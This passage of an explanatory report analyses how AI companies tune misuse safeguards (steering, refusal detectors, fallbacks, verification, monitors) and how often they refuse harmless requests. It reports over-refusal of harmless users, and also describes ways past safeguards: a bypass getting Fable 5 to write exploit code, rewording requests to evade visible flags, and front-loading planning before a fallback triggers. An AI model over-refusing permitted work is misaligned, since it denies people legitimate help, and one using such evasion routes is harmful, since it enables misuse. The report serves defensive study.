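2. They extracted the refusal vector, v, in the same way, from instructions followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a helpful answer.
3. When a new prompt arrives, the system measures the similarity between the model's activations, h, and their projection onto c.
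4. If the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold, the system replaces h with h + αv for the whole answer, where α sets the strength. Otherwise it leaves h alone.

They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Each cell below gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Always-on steering | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
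| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% / 1% | 98% / 92% | 83% / 2% |
| Danube 3 | 46% / 1% | 77% / 46% | 70% / 2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81% / 3% | 84% / 81% | 87% / 3% |
| Average of all seven | 44% / 2% | 93% / 85% | 84% / 4% |

Always-on steering cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 56% to 7% on average, so e is about 0.88 if every refusal prevents the harm. It also made the models refuse another 84% of harmless prompts on average, so B is about 0.84 of a needless refusal. Results varied widely between models. On Qwen 1.5 32B, e was only about 0.2, while B was still about 0.78. If a harmful exchange is as bad as 100 needless refusals, the threshold would be about 1% for the average model and 4% for Qwen.

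Compared with steering every prompt, steering only those the detector flagged reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 9 percentage points and refusals of harmless prompts by 82 points. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful, steering every prompt would be better only if a harmful answer were at least 90,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. But the harmless prompts were easy to recognise, with a typical one asking for two countries that use the euro.

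### Harder tests of conditional steering

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used harmless prompts that resemble attacks. For each model, they collected 50 prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from it. A language model wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt and ten harmless lookalikes, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. The table averages results across four models and includes two newer methods. AdaSteer adjusts steering strength to the prompt, and AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to leave harmless prompts unaffected.

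| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | Change in MMLU exam score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 2% | 0 |
| Always-on steering | 90% | 48% | −16.5 |
| Conditional steering | 73% | 20% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | −7.0 |

Both newer methods refused more attacks and fewer harmless lookalikes than conditional steering, but they lowered exam scores more. The best method therefore depends on what harmless users ask. General exam scores can also fail to reflect most of the side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of lookalikes by 26 points.

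By contrast, when Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied conditional steering to the same Llama model in *ALTSTEER*, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. The detector had learned to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, but it classified many mathematics questions as harmful. The two studies' results probably differ because the teams tuned their detectors differently.

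Kwon and colleagues' own detector triggers steering only when the model's activations, averaged over all layers, already lean towards refusal. With this detector, the model's accuracy on mathematics was 74.3%. The published figures imply that the detector missed 24% of harmful prompts and flagged about 2% of harmless ones. A version that used only the last layer missed 11% of harmful prompts but flagged about 9% of harmless ones. Kwon and colleagues chose the all-layer version because needless steering makes the model less useful.

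Their intervention is also milder than a bare refusal. It steers the model first to refuse, then gradually towards explaining why and suggesting a safe alternative. On Llama, the share of harmful prompts that received an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those alternatives that contained harmful material also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. Responses with unsafe alternatives therefore rose from about 2% to about 13% of all responses to harmful prompts. These figures exclude harmful answers that offered no alternative, so they do not give a value for e. But they suggest that an intervention meant to be more helpful can give attackers harmful material they would not otherwise have received.

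### Triggering a refusal instead of changing the model

With steering, a harmful answer can get through because the detector missed the prompt or because the steering failed. A fixed refusal avoids the second problem. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared such a refusal with three always-on measures in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two models that accept images as well as text. Both models contain many small networks called experts, and a router scores the experts to choose which ones process each token. The detector is a simple classifier that reads these scores, known as router logits, at the end of the prompt. If it estimates at least a 40% chance of harm, the user gets the fixed refusal.

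The always-on measures were a safety instruction in the prompt, further training on safe responses, and steering the router towards experts associated with refusal. The table shows the version of each measure with the lowest overall error. The harmful requests are of four kinds, weighted equally, including pairs of an image and a question that are harmless on their own but dangerous together.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL: harmless refused | Qwen3-VL: harmful answered | Kimi-VL: harmless refused | Kimi-VL: harmful answered |
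|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 41% | 3% | 84% |
| Safety instruction | 6% | 27% | 1% | 78% |
| Further training | 2% | 41% | 28.5% | 24% |
| Steering the router | 3% | 39% | 0.5% | 84% |
| Detector and refusal | 5.5% | 4% | 12% | 4% |

Steering the router had an e close to zero on both models, even though the router's scores were excellent evidence of harm. This shows that a signal useful for detecting harm may not be useful for controlling it.

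Yang and colleagues varied the detector's threshold and found that the trade-off between the two errors was worst for harmful images paired with innocent questions. The other three kinds of harmful request were fairly easy to separate from harmless requests across a range of thresholds. At the chosen threshold of 0.4, the detector missed about 14% of the harmful images with innocent questions on each model.

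The same threshold produced more than twice as many needless refusals on Kimi-VL as on Qwen3-VL, so a company can't copy it from one model to another. The detector also reduced Kimi-VL's score on a general test of image questions from 43% to 37%. Its performance on new kinds of attack is uncertain. It stopped every attack in two unfamiliar test sets, but it missed 83% of attacks that paired harmful images with innocent questions when the researchers left that kind of attack out of its training.

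### Filtering questions and reviewing answers

A company can also wait for the model's answer before deciding whether to withhold it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested this with the Jev detector guarding a small Qwen model. Of the 970 test prompts, 720 were harmful, with 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest, a test of excessive caution. The other 250, also from XSTest, were harmless but sounded alarming, such as "What is suicide?"

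The study compared three systems. The first had no filter. The second blocked every prompt that scored at least 0.5. The third, a tiered system, blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and answered those that scored below 0.3. For scores in between, Jev reviewed the model's answer and blocked it if the answer itself scored at least 0.5.

| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
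|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input filter | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered system | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The tiered system's results break down by stage as follows.

| Outcome | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, XSTest | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev blocked the prompt | 510 | 151 | 1 |
| The model itself refused | 5 | 7 | 3 |
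| Jev blocked the answer | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| The user got an answer | 3 | 37 | 240 |

Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. Without this review, the system would have answered 47 harmful prompts instead of 40 and refused 4 harmless ones instead of 10. With one harmful prompt in every 10,000, these error rates would justify the review only if a harmful answer were about 25,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. Real traffic contains far fewer alarming but harmless questions than this test did, so the required ratio would be lower in practice.

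Part of the problem is that Jev received the answer without the question. It blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a television show and passed one to "How do I snipe a local politician?" The "food flavorings" attack exploits the same limitation.

Jev's F1 score for detecting harmful prompts peaked at 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60, but the entire input-filter system performed best at a threshold of 0.74. The researchers scored the system by counting every refused prompt as classified harmful and every answered one as classified harmless, and the average F1 for the two classes peaked at 0.948. The difference in measures may explain some of the gap. But the model also refused 27% of the harmful prompts without the filter, so catching those prompts adds no protection. A company should therefore choose its threshold by testing the filter and the model together.

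Tuning also removed most of the tiered system's apparent advantage. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the input filter refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered system, but answered 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with the tiered system's 5.6%. Retuning the tiered system reduced the share of harmful prompts it answered to 3.9%. The researchers then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, with a 10% limit on refusals of harmless prompts, and tested them on the rest. Both systems answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones, and the tuned tiered system no longer reviewed any answers.

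These answer counts overstate the harm somewhat. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. An estimate of e based only on refusals would count blocking those six as preventing harm.

### What a fallback costs harmless users

The loss in quality from a fallback depends on how much worse the weaker model's answer is. Researchers can measure this unusually directly by comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 answers most of them itself.

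Independent testers found fallback rates that varied widely between benchmarks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. On ProgramBench, the rate was 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models attributes this to the test's requirement that a model rebuild a program from its compiled version, one of the activities the cybersecurity detectors block. None of these testers was attacking anything, so these rates mostly measure how often the safeguard affects legitimate work of each kind.

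Scores on three tests give rough estimates of B. The table shows how many points Fable 5 would lose, relative to Mythos 5, if the safeguard refused flagged tasks or sent them to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Loss with refusals | Loss with fallback | Fallback loss as a share of refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 38.5 | 0.9 | 2% |
| ProgramBench | 84 to 93 | 5 | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work in a computer terminal | about 18 | 3.7 | 20% |

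On GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% for Fable 5 with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5, so the small loss with fallback may partly reflect differences between the two tests. The ProgramBench row compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 directly, because Opus would answer every task.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of attempts falling back. Calculating the refusal loss requires assuming that Mythos 5 would have succeeded on those attempts at its average rate. The 3.7-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

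The earlier example assumed that a fallback is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, which is within the range of these estimates, but the estimates leave out some harms. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a user could easily mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. The same false positive could therefore give one developer a slightly worse answer and prevent another from completing the task at all.

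The next generation, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows a similar loss on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of 66 tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 attempts and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. Since the underlying model is the same, the 5.1-point gap estimates how much Fable's stricter safeguards lower its score on this kind of work. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is only about twice its own standard error. Without a fallback rate for this test, we can't calculate the loss per fallback.

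In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly lists penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities among the tasks that Fable 5.1 still passes to Opus models. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the safeguards removed more than half of Fable 5.1's lead over it on that benchmark.

### What the weaker model gives an attacker

A milder intervention permits a lower threshold because it does less damage when it flags a harmless user. But a fallback to a weaker model may still help an attacker, which lowers e. With A = 0, the threshold falls only if B falls by a larger factor than e. For example, if H is 10,000, a refusal with B = 1 and e = 1 has a threshold of 0.01%. A fallback with B = 0.06, as on ProgramBench, has a threshold of about 0.0012% if it prevents half of the harm (e = 0.5), but 0.01% if it prevents only 6% (e = 0.06).

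When two models perform similarly, falling back from the stronger to the weaker has little effect on harmless users, but it can also do little to stop attackers. If attacks were like the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, replacing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 would reduce an attacker's success rate only from 60.9% to 52.3%, an e of about 0.14. The gap between stronger and weaker models is wider on tasks that resemble attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, and that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. A fallback therefore makes most sense where harmful work depends on the stronger model and harmless work mostly does not.

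Even then, a fallback is a poor replacement for refusals when harm is severe. If it prevents half of the harm, the other half remains no matter how accurate the detector is. It works better as an additional step for less suspicious requests. With the values above, the company should send a request to the weaker model when the probability of harm is between about 0.0012% and 0.019%, and refuse it when the probability is higher. The table shows this policy applied to 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, using the same bell curves as the earlier examples.

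| | Refusals only | Refusals and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges refused | 9,000 | 6,200 |
| Harmless exchanges sent to the weaker model | 0 | 21,200 |
| Total loss to harmless users, in needless refusals | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Remaining harm, in fully answered harmful exchanges | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The combined system affects three times as many harmless users, but their total loss is smaller, and slightly less harm gets through. Fable 5 has a similar arrangement for biology and chemistry. Anthropic kept the detectors that block help with weapons outright and added broader ones that trigger the fallback. Anthropic's other recent leading models also have the blocking detectors, which limits what an attacker can get from the weaker model.

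A fallback also can't undo help that the stronger model has already given. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials, once a detector flagged a task, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of it. An attacker whose early steps look innocent could get the stronger model to plan the work and leave the remaining steps to the weaker one. The value of e for long tasks therefore depends on both how early the detector triggers and the difference between the two models.

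## What happened when AI companies deployed such safeguards

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and its successors five times in the five months after launch. The first two changes led to more flags on harmless requests, and the last three led to far fewer. Anthropic publicly explained each change, so the case shows why a company raises or lowers a threshold.

| Date (2026) | Event | Effect on users |
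|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with a wide safety margin | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| June 11 | A visible safeguard replaces a hidden one | More false positives |
| June 12 | US export controls | Nobody can use Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity detector | More flags on ordinary coding |
| August 7 | Narrower biology detector | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
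| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

### Launching early with a broad filter

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It released Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's detectors screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

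Anthropic said it had tuned the detectors conservatively so it could release the model safely and quickly. The figure of under 5% is a share of sessions, which can contain many exchanges. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, that figure would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the refusal rate of the production system in the Constitutional Classifiers trials. If flags clustered in a few sessions, the share of exchanges would be higher.

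Users' block rates varied widely around the average. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The developer Osmani lists "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal and a question about lobe-finned fish among the queries that Fable 5 passed to Opus. But Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks and found no blocks. By the rule of three, the block rate on tasks like these was probably below 1.5%.

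Anthropic defends the broad filter as the alternative to a delay. It estimated that waiting for a better biology detector would have kept the model from users for weeks or months. A harmless user whose question falls back to Opus 4.8 gets roughly the answer they would have received during that delay, so a needless fallback leaves them little worse off than waiting would have. Everyone whose session triggers no fallback gets a better model.

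This argument covers only harmless users. The launch also gave attackers a chance to get past the detectors, so the decision depends on how often they would succeed and how much harm they could do. Anthropic's evidence on this was encouraging but incomplete. More than 1,000 hours of bounty hunting produced no universal jailbreak. An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing.

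### Hidden and visible safeguards

Anthropic told users whenever one of these detectors caused a fallback. Another safeguard, which limited the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models, was at first invisible to users. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised the models' system card to describe a replacement that triggers a visible fallback to an Opus model.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it had chosen invisible safeguards: it could target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It expected more false positives with visible safeguards until it had improved the detectors, because people can work around visible safeguards more easily.

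The bell curves from the earlier examples show how large this effect could be. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Attackers who can see the flags reword their requests, which lowers the average score of harmful exchanges by half a standard deviation. At the same threshold, recall falls to about 87%. To restore 95% recall, the company has to lower the threshold until the detector flags about 0.5% of harmless exchanges, five times as many as before.

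Harmless users would still be better off if a visible false positive harmed them less than a fifth as much as a hidden one. That is plausible, because someone who doesn't know about an intervention may mistake the result for the model's best work and has no reason to try another tool or complain. Anthropic asked users to report mistaken flags through a command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the fallback or an appeal form. None of these helps with a safeguard that users can't see, so outsiders had little way to check that its false positives were rare.

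### The export controls

On June 12, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

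The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic had advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. A bypass so soon after launch was evidence of a gap in those safeguards, and it took time to establish how much the gap exposed.

Anthropic's own tests suggested that it exposed little. Opus 4.8 and other less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security practitioners considered the government's export controls misguided.

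If Anthropic is right, blocking this behaviour prevents little harm by itself. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can do the same work, so e, the share of the harm the intervention prevents, is close to zero. The better reason to block it is that the same technique might later work on something more dangerous.

Suspending Fable 5 amounted to intervening on every exchange. Its users, the great majority of whom had never triggered a detector, lost access for 19 days.

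Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new detector that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). This figure is recall against a single known technique, so the detector's overall miss rate could be much higher than 1%. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, but it gave no error rates.

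The new detector flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor, which tests models on professional tasks, found that Fable 5's score for debugging from production-style data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on other professional work barely changed. The filter that downgrades biology questions was already as broad on June 9, before the export controls, although Osmani suspects that the government's review explains those downgrades too.

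### What the safety margin covers

After the return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity detectors should and should not block. The list has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Policy for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
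| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin causes some blocks |

In the second category, Anthropic blocks work that security professionals do every day. Like the blocks on virology, these count as correct flags under its policy, even when the customer has permission to attack the system. As Anthropic notes, whether a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have, which a detector can't reliably determine from the text.

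The policy also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could find, but to let it find the rest so defenders can fix them. As public tools improve, answering a given request adds less harm, so the threshold for blocking it should rise even if the detector stays the same.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious if no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

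The example comes from a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
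- How much effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

A scale like this lets a company weight misses differently in its error budget. If each level were five times as serious as the last, one critical jailbreak would count as much as 125 jailbreaks at level 1. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic would presumably have rated most of the June report this way. Reviewers may raise a rating if they think the formula understates the risk, but may not lower it.

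### Fewer flags on biology

Anthropic had blocked biology so broadly because it believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because such a person can disguise the work as medicine. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

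Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it revised the detector's rules for the August update, and it described permitted uses in more detail. The changes mainly helped doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then went to the newer Opus 5.

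If biology fallbacks fall by 85% and the number of other fallbacks stays the same, a product's total fallbacks fall by 0.85 × s, where s is the share that biology had caused. A 67% fall in the total would therefore mean that biology had caused about 79% of fallbacks, a 17% fall would mean 20%, and a 7% fall would mean about 8%. The share depends on how much of a product's traffic concerns biology, so it is probably high on a general chat service, where people ask about their health, and low in a coding tool.

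### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

By September, the false positives had become a commercial problem. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. If 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had involved vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows, a fall from 100 to 40 would mean that the other interventions fell from 70 to 40, or by 43%. Only that 43% reduction could reflect a more accurate detector, and some of it might come from a higher threshold.

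The announcement also describes the same change as 60% fewer false positives. Both descriptions can be accurate only if nearly all the interventions had been false positives or if correct flags also fell by about 60%. Such a drop in correct flags would be worrying if those flags had been stopping attacks, but not if they had only been stopping vulnerability searches that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

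For biology, the announcement reports an 85% fall in flags on harmless elementary and medical questions. This figure is narrower than the August one, which covered all biology fallbacks. Professional researchers saw much less improvement. LatchBio, a biology software company, reported that Fable 5.1 refused every long task in its benchmarks and nearly all the tasks about biosecurity and therapeutics.

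In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing on three Anthropic products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

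These three percentages reveal roughly how Fable 5.1's blocks were divided. If c is the share that concerned cybersecurity, and all the rest concerned biology, then

0.60c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.55,

which gives c = 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks therefore concerned cybersecurity, though the published figures are rounded, and a total of 53% or 57% would change the answer to 65% or 85%.

If the successive reductions applied to the same mix of requests, cybersecurity blocks would now be at 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of their level before Fable 5.1, and biology blocks at 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% of their level at launch. The true falls may differ because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and in different units. The flag rate can also fall without any improvement in the detectors if people who keep triggering them move to a competitor.

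### What is known about misses

Anthropic has published these reductions in flags, but not the blocking detectors' miss rates before and after. Pogorelec reports that the company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated attacks by Gray Swan, and said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five severity levels, so this statement does not rule out serious jailbreaks at lower levels.

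The closest thing to a published recall figure for Fable 5 is for a different detector, which checks conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

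At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it classified as high priority. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger detector, which also makes mistakes. If that detector misses a fifth of harmful conversations and self-assessment misses the same ones, true recall is about 62%.

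A 1% false positive rate is more tolerable for later review than for refusals, because staff can check the highest-priority cases first and a false positive does not interrupt the user.

Zhang and colleagues write that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It could also help estimate how much misuse the blocking detectors miss. Suppose staff confirmed that 200 conversations flagged by self-assessment were harmful, and the blocking detectors had caught 180 of them. The detectors' recall would be about 90% if the two methods made independent mistakes, but lower if both tended to miss the same attacks.

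A company needs records of what people typed to look for cases its detector missed. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Business customers objected, and Anthropic responded with a system that keeps the data on infrastructure the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review of that data, which protects privacy but may make it harder for Anthropic to measure its error rates across all customers.

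### Separate thresholds for verified users

Anthropic checks who professional users are and then loosens the detectors that affect their work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Pogorelec describe the current arrangements.

| Access | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Everyone | Cybersecurity flags go to Opus 4.8 and biology flags to Opus 5 |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that Anthropic has approved | Looser for cybersecurity |
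| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists that Anthropic has approved | Looser for biology |
| Claude Security | Business customers, even without verification | Mythos 5.2 works only inside a tool that scans code and tracks fixes |

Each verification programme loosens the safeguards for one field. A vaccine researcher approved by Anthropic gets more help with virology but no extra help with hacking. Claude Security limits what a customer can do with the model instead of checking who the customer is.

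Verification is also a detector, which rejects some honest applicants (false positives) and accepts some attackers (misses). Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants is an attacker and the programme accepts 80% of honest applicants. The table shows the resulting share of attackers among approved users.

| Attackers rejected | Attackers among approved users |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 80,000 |
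| 99.9% | 1 in 800,000 |

Attackers have more reason to apply than other people do, so if only 1 in 10,000 members of the public is an attacker, a programme that rejects 90% of attackers still admits a group slightly more dangerous than the public. A programme that rejects 99% can justify a looser threshold. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 needless refusals and everyone is equally active, the detector in the earlier examples should flag about 0.9% of harmless exchanges from the public but only about 0.25% from people admitted by the stricter programme.

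Verification also takes time, and until it is finished, professionals face the same threshold as the public. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Even a trustworthy foreign laboratory could therefore have to use the fallback.

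### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's biology safeguard has two stages. A topic classifier first checks whether the conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor (a language model that works through the content before judging it) decides whether the answer is dangerous. Fable 5's biology filter at launch resembled the first stage alone, because it sent almost everything about biology to a weaker model.

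This invented example shows the effect of the second tier. Suppose 3% of harmless exchanges concern biology, and the topic classifier flags all of these and 98% of harmful exchanges. Suppose also that the reasoning monitor flags 85% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade's recall is then 98% × 85%, or about 83%. The table compares the two designs on 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with the same intervention in each.

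| | Topic classifier alone | Both tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges missed | 2 | 17 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 30,000 | 300 |

Adding the second tier spares about 2,000 harmless users for each extra miss. If every flag led to a refusal, the topic classifier alone would be better only if preventing a miss were worth more than 2,000 needless refusals. The benchmark comparisons of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggested that a fallback is 2% to 20% as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, so using fallbacks instead lowers that threshold to between 40 and 400 refusals. If the fallback prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to between 80 and 800.

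Anthropic's broad filter was easier to justify because it triggered a fallback. It would be much harder to justify for developers who receive refusals because they have not configured a fallback.

OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor can stop an AI agent halfway through a long task, which may waste hours of work. Stopping the agent therefore needs stronger evidence than switching to a weaker model that can continue the task.

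## What the records of content platforms show

AI companies have published little about how often their safeguards make mistakes. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok have flagged posts automatically for much longer, and they publish counts of removals, appeals and reinstatements. YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025 changed how readily they removed posts and then reported some of the results.

### How platforms divide the work

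A typical platform sets two thresholds on the detector's score. It automatically removes posts that score above the upper one, sends posts between the two to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up. Users can appeal removals. Bursztein recommends human review when the stakes are high and the detector is unsure, and treats appeals as a way to catch errors afterwards.

In principle, a platform sets both thresholds according to how bad each kind of error is, but the band between them can't contain more posts than the reviewers have time to read. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and has 50 reviewers who each check 400, for a total of 20,000.

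| Score | Posts per day | Share that break the rules | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 40,000 | 97% | Remove automatically |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 70% | Review |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 40% | Review |
| Below 0.60 | 9,940,000 | 0.1% | Leave up |

If half of the reviewers are away, the queue still receives 20,000 posts a day, but the remaining staff clear only 10,000. After 30 days the backlog is 300,000 posts, and a new post waits another 30 days for a decision. To stop the backlog from growing, the platform has to narrow the band. If it raises the lower threshold to 0.80, it leaves up another 4,000 harmful posts a day. If it lowers the upper threshold to 0.80, it wrongly removes another 3,000 harmless posts a day. Assuming reviewers make no mistakes, lowering the upper threshold is better if leaving up a harmful post is more than three-quarters as bad as removing a harmless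 one.

Software can also shorten the review queue. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes language models that remove posts from the queue when highly confident that the posts break no rule. If such a model correctly cleared 5,000 posts a day in the example, reviewers could instead read 5,000 posts below the lower threshold.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers from working. Normally, machine learning flags suspicious videos and people then review them, finding that millions each quarter don't break the rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have flagged only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could handle, but chose to remove more videos without review. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals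 in those areas more than tripled.

The totals below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeals data from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
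| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

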